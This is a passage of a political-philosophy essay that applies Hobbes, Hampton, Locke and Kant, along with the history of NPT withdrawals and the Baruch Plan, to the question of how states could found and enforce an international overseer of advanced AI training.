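Hobbes's text would not support a government that went further and claimed that building advanced AI is self-defence, so that any promise to stop is void. His subjects keep the right to resist force that is coming at them, but they give up the right to decide for themselves which preparations their safety requires, since keeping that right would leave them in the condition of war. A state that had fully submitted could therefore fight off an attack, but fear of a future attack would not entitle it to train a larger model.

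The other right is to refuse to accuse oneself. Hobbes holds that a covenant to do so "without assurance of pardon" is void for the same reason, since punishment follows the accusation and nobody has to help bring force on themselves. Oversight of AI relies heavily on self-accusation. New York, for example, will require developers to report incidents and will have the power to fine them. A developer that learns of an incident before anyone else does will consider what penalties its report could lead to.

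Companies cannot claim the right against self-accusation as people can, because Hobbes bases it on bodily harm and a company has no body. American law draws a similar line, since the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination protects people but not corporations. A legislature can therefore fairly require OpenAI to report on itself. But the engineers who have the information can lose their jobs or face prosecution. Hobbes's extension of the right fits their case quite well. He says nobody is bound to accuse a person whose condemnation would bring misery on the accuser, such as a father, a wife or a benefactor, and that such testimony is unreliable anyway. An employer is a kind of benefactor, and California's whistleblower protections reduce some of the misery that engineers risk by accusing one.

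The obvious remedy is to offer the pardon, which modern lawyers would call a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish people who meet certain conditions. American aviation has had one since the 1970s. Pilots who report an unintentional breach of the rules to NASA within ten days can normally avoid a fine or licence suspension, but the promise excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate breaches. A similar rule for AI would have to exclude deliberate breaches, or a developer could train a forbidden model and then report it to avoid penalties. The developers with most to hide would then stay silent, so an overseer would have to find deliberate breaches by inspection.

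### Master or agent

The right of self-defence is hard to reconcile with the rest of Hobbes's theory, a problem at the centre of the philosopher Jean Hampton's *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). According to *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (1993), Hampton reads Hobbes's official argument as an *alienation* theory, in which subjects permanently hand over all their rights and the ruler stands to them as a master to slaves. But Hobbes's account of human psychology implies that people always keep the right to defend themselves, so they cannot have handed over everything. Hampton concludes that the argument for absolute rule fails.

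In its place Hampton reconstructs a fallback position from passages that other readers had neglected. On this *agency* theory, the people hire a ruler with limited power, as a client hires a lawyer. In *Critical Notice*, a review of the book, Zenzinger notes that Hobbes's earliest commentators had already seen that a "virtually boundless" right of self-defence seems to leave the sovereign too weak to end the war. One of them, Bishop John Bramhall, said that *Leviathan* should have been called the rebel's catechism. Hampton answers that the people never needed an absolute sovereign.

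Supporters of an AI overseer should find agency more attractive, since no government will become a slave. Agency also removes the need to show that control over AI can be separated from a state's other powers, because clients routinely hire lawyers for a single matter. But Hobbes's objection about the missing judge applies to agents as well. If the client may decide at any moment that the lawyer has failed and dismiss him, the client's own judgement still governs. Zenzinger also doubts that the agency version deals with the short-sighted people in Hampton's account, who either do not see that they will meet the same partners again or do not much care what happens later. Zenzinger does not discuss governments, but such people could dismiss an agent that had cost them a profitable year.

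The body's authority therefore depends heavily on who can dismiss it. If dismissal required a majority of states, a single government with a grievance would still be bound. If each state could dismiss the body for itself, the body would have authority over a state only as long as that state was content. Arms control treaties usually let each state withdraw on its own.

### A mandate that a state can take back

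The authority a treaty creates is limited to a subject, depends on conditions, often runs for a fixed term, and can usually be revoked. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has all these features except a fixed term, which its members removed in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. Under Article X, a state may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give the other parties and the United Nations Security Council three months' notice and state its reasons.

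Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, explains that the events a state cites to justify withdrawal need not be objectively real, because the state decides for itself. Customary law may require it to decide in good faith, but the treaty provides nobody to judge whether it has. Article X therefore leaves states very close to Hobbes's condition of war, in which people judge their own fears and a new cause of fear cancels a covenant, although the treaty was meant to restrain that condition.

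North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and accepted inspections in 1992. Its news agency, KCNA, later explained that its parliament had approved the inspections "on the premise" that no member would deploy nuclear weapons in Korea or threaten it with them, so North Korea regarded its consent as conditional from the start. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the IAEA asked in February 1993 for a special inspection of sites that North Korea had closed to it. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

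North Korea claimed that its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was justified by a military exercise by the United States and South Korea and by the inspection request itself. Bunn and Rhinelander report in *NPT Withdrawal* that most of the Security Council wanted to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty, but China would not agree. In June, one day before the withdrawal took effect, North Korea suspended it during talks with the United States. A 1994 deal froze North Korea's plutonium production for nearly a decade.

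The second exit was quicker. After American officials confronted North Korea over work on enriching uranium, North Korea ordered the inspectors out in December 2002. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty at once, arguing that it had served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* quotes its assurance that it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons" at that stage, but North Korea tested one in 2006.

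Kirgis thinks the short notice probably did not invalidate the withdrawal, because the treaty requires notice but does not make it a condition of leaving. States harmed by the haste could in theory claim compensation. The inspection agreement ended with membership, so the inspectors lost their legal right to be in the country when other states most wanted them there. Ford notes in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that both withdrawal announcements followed the discovery of a violation. If a state can still leave after inspectors have caught it, the right of exit protects states that cheat as well as those that feel threatened.

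Bunn and Rhinelander argue that the right to withdraw is weaker than it looks. The negotiators copied most of Article X from the 1963 test ban treaty, but added a duty to notify the Security Council and give reasons. When Brazil complained that this would restrict withdrawal, the Soviet delegate agreed. On this reading, the Council may delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or forbid it, and can authorise force. Bunn and Rhinelander also list proposals from 2004 for making withdrawal less rewarding. France wanted a departing state to remain responsible for earlier violations and return what it had acquired as a member. Germany wanted equipment and know-how acquired during membership to remain under inspection permanently.

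An AI treaty could borrow some of this. Chips are physical objects, so a rule that chips bought under the treaty must be monitored permanently would at least make sense. But a model is a file that a departing state can copy, and nobody can return know-how. The larger obstacle is the Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a resolution as permanent members. The Council could in principle hold North Korea or Iran to a treaty, but not the two countries that an AI treaty would exist to restrain.

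Iran may soon provide another test. In September a member of its parliament proposed leaving the nuclear treaty, arguing that after the attacks on the country, membership brought it only harm, according to *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (فيتو, 2026), an Egyptian news report. A colleague replied that Iran would not leave, and that the time to leave was after it had a weapon. Hobbes's Fool would give the same advice, to keep the covenant until one is strong enough to do without it. By late November, the chairman of the parliament's national security committee was saying that members were ready to pass an exit law urgently, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026).

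Still, most members have stayed for decades even though Article X lets them withdraw, and the treaty would have had far fewer members without that right, because a state loses less by joining a treaty it can leave. An AI treaty that did not allow withdrawal might attract only states that have no AI to give up.

### Agreement "for a limited time"

Fixed-term treaties raise a separate difficulty. In chapter 17 Hobbes argues that people do not become secure by letting one judgement direct them "for a limited time; as in one battle, or one war". Once they have won, they have no common enemy, or they disagree about who the enemy is. A temporary halt to AI development could face the same problem. Governments might unite against a system that frightened all of them, then disagree about whether the next one was a danger or an asset.

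In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a known end date undermines restraint. Suppose two governments agree to hold back for exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both race. Since they will race in the tenth anyway, neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Restraint can last under an indefinite treaty, even one that may collapse. If each round carries a chance *q* that the treaty will collapse for some outside reason, the weight that a government gives the next round falls from *d* to *d*(1 − *q*). Restraint holds as long as this weight is at least 1/3, so a government with a *d* of 0.9 will hold back at a collapse risk of up to about 63 per cent a round.

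Hobbes asked for an authority that would last all of people's lives, but this calculation suggests that it is enough for the parties not to know when it will end. The calculation assumes, as before, that the parties notice a breach quickly and that no party can win for good through a single breach. It does not apply where racing alone is dangerous to the racer, since each side then prefers to hold back even in the last round, provided the other does.

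### One order under three regimes

Suppose inspectors order a developer to stop a training run because an early version of the model did alarmingly well on a test of biological knowledge. The developer's engineers think, perhaps correctly, that the test was faulty.

A developer that is a subject in *Leviathan* must stop if the sovereign orders it to. It may petition quietly, but it may not call the order unjust, because the order counts as its own act. The sovereign may have acted wickedly (Hobbes's word is "iniquity") but has not wronged the developer. Chapter 21 lets subjects sue the sovereign in some cases, such as over a penalty under an existing law, and the sovereign's own judges hear the case. Subjects cannot sue if the sovereign relies on sovereign power alone. The engineers may resist soldiers who come to kill or jail them, but they may not fight to keep the computers running.

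On Hobbes's account, the overseer's order would not have to be correct to be binding. In chapter 5 he says that when people disagree about a sum, they must accept some arbitrator's reason as right reason or else come to blows. That argument is good when the danger is the quarrel but weaker when the danger is the model, because a wrong answer about a pathogen does harm whether or not everyone accepts it. A mistaken halt wastes only time and money. But if the overseer mistakenly let a run go ahead, the doubts of the developer's engineers would be worth hearing, and full submission gives them no right to be heard.

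The United States does not yet have a national regulator with the power to halt training. Under such a regulator, the developer would also have to stop, but it could go to court the same day. American judges can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary" or outside the powers that Congress gave it, and can suspend an order while they consider the case. The developer could also ask Congress to change the law. These remedies are slow. A two-year case would help a company little if its model was out of date in six months, so a mistaken halt might be final in practice. Hobbes would recognise most of this arrangement, because the regulator is a minister, and people may appeal from a minister to whoever appointed him.

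A treaty body would normally address its order to the government, which would have to pass it on to the developer. The developer's best move is then to persuade its government that the test was faulty, and officials who already worry about falling behind will be sympathetic. The government could dispute the finding or delay carrying out the order. If the treaty had a clause like Article X, the government could also announce its withdrawal on the grounds that the halt itself had jeopardised its supreme interests, as North Korea did with the special inspection. It would have to give three months' notice, a modest delay for a large training run, after which the run could lawfully resume. ESIL's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* makes the equivalent point that leaving would remove the main legal argument against Iran's nuclear programme.

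So the same order is final in the first case, open to appeal in the second, and in the third depends on the consent of the government whose developer it restricts. The order still carries weight in the third case, because leaving a treaty is a public act that alarms other countries and may bring sanctions, and a government would be unlikely to do that over one doubtful test. It would be much more tempted to leave if the halted model promised a decisive lead, which is the situation the treaty is meant for.

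### Polecats and lions

John Locke's objection to absolute rule would also apply to an oversight body whose orders nobody could escape. Writing a generation after Hobbes, he argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* that people would be foolish to leave the state of nature and submit to an absolute ruler. They would be guarding against polecats and foxes while thinking it safe to be "devoured by lions". He added that a person is worse off facing one man with 100,000 others at his command than facing 100,000 men who each act alone.

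People hand over much less in Locke's contract than in Hobbes's. According to the introduction to an edition of Rousseau's *Social Contract*, Locke's people give up only their individual power to punish wrongdoers, not their power over property. Officials exercise the power to punish under rules that the community or its legislature has agreed on. The founders of an AI overseer on this model would publish the rules first, and the overseer could halt a training run only for breaking one.

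Modern versions of the objection are about concentrated power. Bostrom worries that a bad faction could capture a world authority, and Croucher fears a perfect surveillance state. The worry is stronger for an overseer of AI developers, because it would know where the world's most capable systems were and how to stop them. Whoever captured it could halt everyone else's development and continue their own.

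At the end of chapter 18, Hobbes anticipates the objection that subjects are miserable when they are exposed to the passions of a ruler with unlimited power. He replies that human life is never without some inconvenience, and that the worst any government does to the people in general is hardly noticeable beside the horrors of civil war. He says people see their taxes through "multiplying glasses" but lack the "prospective glasses" that would show them distant miseries. He also thinks rulers gain nothing by ruining their subjects, because a ruler's strength consists in theirs.

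Hobbes's claim about the worst that governments do is hard to defend after the twentieth century, when several governments killed millions of their own subjects in peacetime. The comparison with civil war is also weaker for AI, because people who accepted an overseer today would be giving up a reasonably orderly life under their own governments. It would be stronger if the alternative were a war between nuclear powers over a data centre, or a system that nobody controlled. The remark about distant miseries applies to both sides, since a captured overseer is a distant misery too.

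Hobbes's assurance that rulers share their subjects' interests fits an AI overseer badly. A king grows rich when his subjects do, but an oversight body would not. Its officials would be blamed for a catastrophe but get little blame for a medicine that went undiscovered because they halted a model, so they would tend to forbid too much. Hobbes's king also needs his subjects' labour and their willingness to fight for him, which limits how badly he can treat them as a whole. A body with the most capable AI systems at its disposal might need very few people and so be less constrained. A body that could only stop other people's training, and had no models of its own, would be much less dangerous, and it would depend on governments to enforce its decisions.

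## How a common power could come into being

Hobbes thinks a sovereign can be created by agreement among equals or by submission to a stronger party, but he says very little about how the agreement would come about. Mikelman (2014), in *Electing the Leviathan*, finds the details in roughly two paragraphs of *Leviathan*. Scholars have long wondered whether the people Hobbes describes could reach such an agreement.

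### The circularity objection

Hobbes says that promises are unsafe without a common power, and also that people create a common power by promising. Together the two claims give this argument:

1. In the condition of war, nobody can rely on anyone else's promise to do something later.
2. People found a common power by promising one another to obey it.
3. Obedience comes later, and has to go on for years.
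4. So people who cannot rely on promises cannot found a common power.
5. People who can rely on promises could promise to leave one another alone, and would not need one.
6. So a common power founded by agreement is either impossible or unnecessary.

Zenzinger calls this "Hobbes's dilemma". Hobbes states half of it in chapter 17, where he says that if a great multitude could keep the peace with no power over them, all mankind could do the same, and there would be "peace without subjection".

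The objection applies almost unchanged to AI. If the United States and China cannot trust each other to stop a training run, neither has much reason to trust the other to obey an overseer that orders it to stop one. If they can trust each other, they can stop without the overseer.

People who wanted a world government to control nuclear weapons faced the same problem. Their case, which Kavka's *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987) calls the "Nuclear World Government Argument", was that such a government was necessary, but this does not show how to create one. Craig recounts in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) that Morgenthau and his fellow realist Reinhold Niebuhr could not explain how a world state would come about, given that neither superpower would accept one.

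One defense of Hobbes is that he never meant the agreement as a plan. He admits in the conclusion of *Leviathan* that there is hardly a state "whose beginnings can in conscience be justified". According to Pomona College's course notes, *Political Philosophy Spring 2021* (2021), the story of a free agreement is meant to show that people would have given the state absolute power even in ideal circumstances. This may well be a good defense of Hobbes, but it doesn't help someone who wants to build an overseer and needs a sequence of events that could actually produce one.

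The fifth premise is the weakest. Mikelman sorts cooperation in the condition of war by how long it lasts and whether everyone acts at once. A gang can rob a farmer together because the job is short and nobody has to go first. Arrangements that last, or in which one side performs before the other, break down. If founding a sovereign were a short job that everyone did at once, people might manage it and still need the sovereign for longer or sequential cooperation. Similarly, two governments that could not trust each other to show restraint for five years might still let each other install monitoring equipment in their data centres on a single day.

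Either government could remove the equipment the following day. A subject who breaks Hobbes's covenant faces a sovereign with the combined strength of everyone else, but the new power does not yet have that strength. The founders therefore need some other reason to keep obeying until it can compel them.

### Choosing a ruler

Jean Hampton thinks that people in Hobbes's condition of war do have such a reason. As Zenzinger describes her argument, people are in a prisoner's dilemma when they deal with one another, but escaping the condition of war is a different game. Suppose they have already settled on a sovereign, and two of them are deciding whether to submit. Anyone who holds out alone faces the sovereign and the other person together. The middle column below gives one person's ranking of the outcomes, with 4 as the best. The last column gives the ranking a nuclear-armed government might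 have if it were deciding whether to submit to an AI overseer.

| What the two parties do | Hampton's people | Two nuclear powers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both submit | 4 | 3 |
| This one submits, the other holds out | 3 | 1 |
| Both hold out | 2 | 2 |
| This one holds out, the other submits | 1 | 4 |

In Hampton's account, each person does better by submitting, whatever the other does. The nuclear powers are back in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by holding out. A government that keeps building while its rival stops gets the lead, and nobody can crush it for doing so.

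The middle column fits most other countries. If the United States and China jointly backed an overseer, a state that depended on them for chips or protection would have little to gain by refusing. Hampton's argument therefore works reasonably well for most countries, but not for the United States and China, which would have to start the process.

People also have to agree on who the sovereign will be. Each would like the job, but each prefers any sovereign to none. Game theorists call this a *coordination problem*, in which the parties all want to agree on one option but differ over which. Hampton suggests a series of ballots in which everybody votes for themselves in the first round and then switches to whoever looks likely to win. Governments often settle such disputes, as when they choose a headquarters or a director. But the voting rule of an AI overseer would decide who could halt whom,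 so the disagreement over it would be much more serious.

Hampton explains the condition of war by supposing that some people are short-sighted, and that prudent people hold back because they cannot tell who is short-sighted. Zenzinger objects that short-sighted people will not bargain or switch their votes for a future benefit, so the prudent would have to found the state and force the rest into it. They can do this only if there are enough of them, but in that case they can cooperate with one another and hardly need a sovereign.

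Zenzinger quantifies this by scoring cooperation at 3 for each side and mutual refusal at 1. If prudent people recognise one another half the time, they start to cooperate once they make up more than 60 per cent of the population. If they recognise one another seven times in ten, about 42 per cent is enough. Zenzinger's sums count some failures twice. The corrected figures are 50 and 36 per cent, so the threshold still falls as recognition improves. When people are better at spotting trustworthy partners, a sovereign has less conflict to end.

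Inspectors and chip-monitoring devices would help governments recognise which of their rivals were keeping an AI agreement. That would make an overseer easier to found, but it would also remove part of the need for one with powers of compulsion. Better verification may therefore lead only to a league with good inspections and no common power over its members.

### Building power step by step

A new sovereign also needs people to enforce its orders. Zenzinger points out that nobody wants to risk their life arresting dangerous criminals unless somebody threatens them into it, and the threat would have to come from enforcers the sovereign does not have yet.

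Hampton's answer draws on David Hume's example of neighbours who want to drain a meadow. If the job takes two people out of three and one has already agreed to help, the next person's decision determines whether the meadow gets drained, so that person may prefer to help. Kavka, in work on rule by fear, pointed out that a ruler can stay in power even if every subject would like to be rid of him, because each obeys out of fear of the others who obey. On this account, power is largely a shared expectation, which can start small and grow.

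In Mikelman's account, power might grow when the winner of a fight spares the loser in exchange for service. A master with one servant is more likely to win the next fight and gain another. Such groups can be stable internally, but Mikelman thinks they stay at war with one another. That is a fair description of the world today, since power has accumulated in states and mostly gone no further.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, simulated a process very like this one with nine agents, all driven by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language model. Each agent began with ten units of land and two of food, and ate one unit of food a day. It had a strength score, some personality traits and a memory of its last 30 events. Every day it could farm, trade, rob another agent or donate, though no agent ever donated anything. An agent facing a robber could fight back or concede. If it conceded,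 the robber became its superior and owed it protection from other robbers.

In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under the same ruler. In the run that Dai and colleagues chart day by day, this happened on day 21. Across 85 runs, most with altered settings, robbery fell from 39 per cent of all actions before the agents had a common ruler to under 4 per cent afterwards, and farming and trade rose.

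A single ruler emerged largely because of the rules. A concession was permanent, and an agent that conceded brought all its subordinates along. All nine agents started out independent, and each concession by an independent agent reduced their number by one, so eight concessions had to produce a single ruler. The model still had to decide whether to concede, but the prompt told it to do so only after losing to the same agent many times. Some of the peace also came from the rules, since subordinates could not refuse a superior's robberies.

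The result depended on the settings. When Dai and colleagues made the model's choices more predictable, the agents at one setting only robbed and resisted. Agents that remembered only the previous day took over 90 days on average to reach a common ruler.

Dai and colleagues describe the outcome as a social contract, though an agent that submits to its robber is following Hobbes's route of acquisition. They do not offer it as evidence about real societies. It is even weaker evidence about states, because the agents could not break their word once they had submitted, and the whole difficulty with states is that they can break theirs. A losing agent could not destroy the winner, as a nuclear power could. GPT-3.5's training data presumably also included many summaries of Hobbes.

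The best example of power growing by steps among real states is probably the European Coal and Steel Community. In 1951 six countries, including France and West Germany, put their coal and steel under a joint High Authority that could fine companies directly, and the European Union grew out of it. Armies then depended on coal and steel, much as they may soon depend on advanced chips. But West Germany was still under occupation, and American troops guarded all six members against the Soviet Union, so the six already had something close to a common power over them, which the United States and China do not.

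The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* reports that some writers think a world government already exists or is emerging from global capitalism. If so, it has done little so far to oversee AI training runs.

### The Baruch Plan

The most serious attempt to create an overseer of a dangerous technology by agreement took place in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

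The first version came from a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and a panel of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that turned uranium into bomb material. The plan included no punishments. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so if a government seized the ones on its own soil, the others would have perhaps a year's warning and plants of their own to fall back on.

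Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, thought that a law without penalties was worthless. On 14 June 1946 he told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that violators must face "condign punishments" and that the permanent members of the Security Council must not be able to veto them. Acheson thought this added nothing, because punishing a great power means going to war with it, however the Security Council votes. He also thought it would probably destroy any chance of Soviet agreement.

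Under the plan, the authority would first begin work, countries would open their territory to its surveys and inspectors, and the system of punishments would come into force. The United States would then stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. Five days after the plan was presented, Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed the reverse order. Every country would first sign a ban on atomic weapons, destroy its stocks within three months, and pass its own laws to punish violations. Countries could then discuss international controls.

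Each side's plan required the other side to perform first, and Hobbes would have advised both governments to refuse. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have shown inspectors its mines and factories and given up its chance of a bomb while the Americans still had theirs, with no guarantee that Washington would ever agree that the last stage had come. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs in return for a promise that nobody could check.

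The Soviet Union had other objections. An authority that owned mines and factories would have had a say in Soviet economic planning, and Soviet leaders did not want foreign inspectors travelling around the country. They also expected to be outvoted, since most members of the United Nations sided with Washington. Hobbes's procedure for founding a state also depends on a vote. Everyone first agrees to accept whichever sovereign "the major part" chooses, and a person who refuses stays in the condition of war, where anyone may destroy him without injustice. A government that expects to be in the minority has good reason not to join such an assembly. On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further in practice.

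Better terms might not have helped. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Soviet physicists started up their first reactor five days before the commission voted. They tested a bomb in 1949. Historians still disagree about how sincere either side was.

The authority Baruch proposed would have had no army, so if it had voted to punish the Soviet Union in 1947, American bombers would have carried out most of the punishment. The plan had the form of an agreement among equals, but the Soviet Union could reasonably see it as submission to the strongest party.

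An AI treaty would face the same quarrel over who goes first, although neither side has a monopoly this time. If the United States and China both froze development where it stands, China would accept second place. If both could train up to the same limit, the United States would give up its lead in computing power while China caught up. Disarmament would also be harder to verify than it was with bombs, because inspectors could watch someone dismantle a bomb, but a developer can delete a model in front of them and keep a copy.

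The steps could be smaller than those in the Baruch Plan, and the two sides could take them closer together in time. Both governments might register their large data centres in the same month, admit inspectors in the next, and only then discuss limits. But if the step that matters most to one side comes last, as it did in 1946, the other side has good reason to delay it.

### Submission to a stronger party

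Hobbes's other route to a common power, conquest, avoids the circularity. People who submit to a conqueror make their promise to him, not to one another, so they do not need to trust one another. He is already strong enough to hold them to it, and he keeps his side of the bargain first, by sparing their lives.

Hobbes argues that a promise made under threat of violence can be binding, though many readers object. A man who promises an enemy a ransom in exchange for his life owes it, because he received something for it. People who found a state by agreement also act from fear, in their case of one another, while the conquered "subject themselves to him they are afraid of". If fear cancelled covenants, no subject anywhere would have a duty to obey. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), by contrast, a treaty is void if one party obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of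 force.

In AI, the counterpart of Hobbes's conqueror is what Nick Bostrom calls a *singleton*. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) he defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a machine. The case for one is that it could quickly end an arms race without anybody having to trust a rival. An overseer that nobody had chosen might also seem preferable to a runaway system that killed everyone.

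After the Second World War, Bertrand Russell similarly suggested that the United States might do well to use its monopoly on the atomic bomb to force the Soviet Union to give up building its own. The United States kept that monopoly for four years but never issued such an ultimatum.

A single state could try the same with AI if it gained a decisive lead, but its rivals would have reason to attack or sabotage the project while they still could. Hobbes would also object to the terms the state would probably impose. In chapter 20 he considers a monarch who rules one nation by agreement and another by conquest, and says it is ignorance to demand more of the conquered nation, because the sovereign is "absolute over both alike". An American president who imposed oversight on Chinese developers and exempted American ones would be making that mistake.

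A coalition could use a milder threat. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together control most of the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. They could sell only to countries that admitted inspectors. This would probably work on most countries, though it would work less well on China, which makes its own chips and is trying hard to improve them.

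The third possibility is an agency that enforces its rules with AI. Zenzinger's objection to a state founded by conquest was that the conqueror needs many enforcers, because unwilling subjects disobey whenever they think they can get away with it, but few people will volunteer. An agency whose systems could watch every data centre and disable the ones that broke the rules would not need volunteers, which would solve a problem that Hobbes's sovereign never quite solves. But it would also lose the ordinary check on rulers, which is that their soldiers and officials may refuse orders. And it would be safe only if the agency could control its own AI systems, when people want an overseer to make sure that such systems are controlled.

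For Hobbes, a conqueror's right to obedience comes only from the promise of the defeated, not from victory itself. A captive kept in chains owes the victor nothing, and may break out and even kill him "justly". He becomes a subject, with a subject's duties, only when the victor trusts him with his liberty in return for his promise. By analogy, a country that an imposed overseer controlled purely by surveillance and threat would be a captive. It could justly rebel at the first opportunity, so the overseer would have to watch it forever. Even power acquired by force therefore requires some trust, though only between the two parties and only after the fighting is over.

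### Leagues

Governments can also make an agreement without appointing anyone to enforce it. Hobbes distrusts leagues between subjects, but he calls leagues between states lawful and "profitable for the time they last". He considers them valid until some just cause of distrust arises. This is the nearest he comes to recommending how states should deal with one another.

He also warns in chapter 17 that joining "a small number of men" gives no security, because when groups are small, a slight addition to either side is enough to decide the fight, which encourages an attack. How many people are enough depends on the strength of the enemy they fear. They have enough when the enemy's advantage is not so plain that it tempts him to attack.

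In AI the comparison would be mainly of computing power. Suppose the members of a league stop training, and an outsider of equal skill continues with a tenth of their computing power. The outsider would need ten years to do what they could have done in one, so the league could pause for a long time. An outsider with half their power would need only two years. A league could therefore leave out most countries without much danger, as long as it included both the United States and China. Better algorithms would shorten all these times. But in a league of only two, a modest advance by either member could give it the advantage over the other.

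Immanuel Kant made the best-known case for a league rather than a world state. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he agreed with Hobbes that states without a common law are in a condition of war. But he argued that although individuals may force one another into a state, nobody may force a state into a larger one, because it already has a lawful constitution. He also thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He added that states do not want a world republic. He proposed instead a voluntary federation that would keep the peace but have no power to coerce its members. It might begin with one strong republic, because citizens who have to pay for a war and fight in it are slow to consent to one, and other states could join over time.

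Scholars disagree about whether Kant regarded the league as the final goal. Kleingeld writes in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* that the standard view is that Kant rejected a world federation as dangerous, unrealistic and incoherent. She argues that he defended the league but kept the world federation as his ideal. Other recent interpreters go further and say that his principles morally require a world state with coercive powers. *International Right and Kant's World-Federation* replies that these interpreters overlook the federation, which Kant offered as a real alternative.

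Kant's league avoids the circularity because its members promise only what they already have some reason to do. If they keep those promises for a while, they may be able to make larger ones. Kant admits that war could still break out at any time. He was counting on slow improvement over generations, which is a problem if dangerous AI arrives within a few years. His starting point is also missing, since one of the two governments that matter most is not a republic in his sense, and the other has shown little interest in leading a federation.

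### Shenzhen and Manchester

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Thorbecke (December 2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

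These talks have not yet produced even a league. For Hobbes, a covenant requires each side to lay down some right by a clear sign, and so far neither government has said which freedoms it has given up. The incident channel may be the most useful part. Since a reasonable suspicion is enough to end an agreement, letting each side ask the other about a strange event before reacting could keep a future agreement from ending.

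Britain has proposed something closer to a league in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In 2027 Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, and will use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

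The compact would cover reporting and perhaps a form of inspection, depending on who carries out the independent checks, out of the four powers of an oversight body. So far it contains nothing about limiting or halting training. This probably improves its chances, because a government gives up much less by reporting an incident than by stopping a training run, and no government has to go first.

Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026). This is close to Hobbes's rule that a person should lay down a right only when others are willing to do the same. The rule suits Britain less well than it would suit the United States, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and Britain would therefore lose little by going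 first.

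## Oversight bodies with no force of their own

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would give nobody the means to compel a government that broke it to comply. For Hobbes, a common power needs "right and force sufficient to compel performance", and a treaty can create only the right. The sociologist Max Weber gave the idea its modern form in 1919, when he defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force in its territory. Security guards and householders may also use force, but only with the state's permission, and the state can defeat any of them who go too far. No international organisation could defeat the United States or China.

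### A penalty greater than the gain

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes holds that people keep their covenants when a coercive power threatens them with "some punishment greater than the benefit they expect" from a breach. In chapter 28, he adds that a harm smaller than the gain is the "price or redemption" of the crime rather than a punishment, and makes people more willing to commit it. New York's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, would be a price in this sense for any developer that saved more by keeping quiet about an incident.

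Someone who is thinking of cheating will also ask whether anybody would notice. If *p* is the chance that others detect the breach, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain, Hobbes's test becomes

*p* × *F* > *G*

As an illustration, suppose a secret training run is worth 10 to a government, and the penalty for it is a loss of 40. The government will keep its word if it thinks the chance of detection is above 25 per cent. If inspectors would catch it only one time in ten, the expected penalty is 4, and it will cheat. It would keep its word if better inspectors raised the chance of detection to 30 per cent, making the expected penalty 12, or if the penalty rose to 110, making the expected penalty 11 with the same poor inspectors.

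Verification raises the chance of detecting a violation, and force raises the penalty. Deterrence depends on the product of the two, so neither is much use when the other is close to zero. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no inspectors, and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only from defectors.

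An overseer also has to detect cheating while others can still punish it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes that a bomb takes about eight kilograms of plutonium and that a state with separated plutonium could make one within weeks, so it aims to detect a diversion of such material within a month. An AI overseer would need a similar estimate of how long a cheat with a hidden data centre would take to build a system that made it safe from everyone else. Once the cheat had that system, nobody could punish it, and *F* would be zero.

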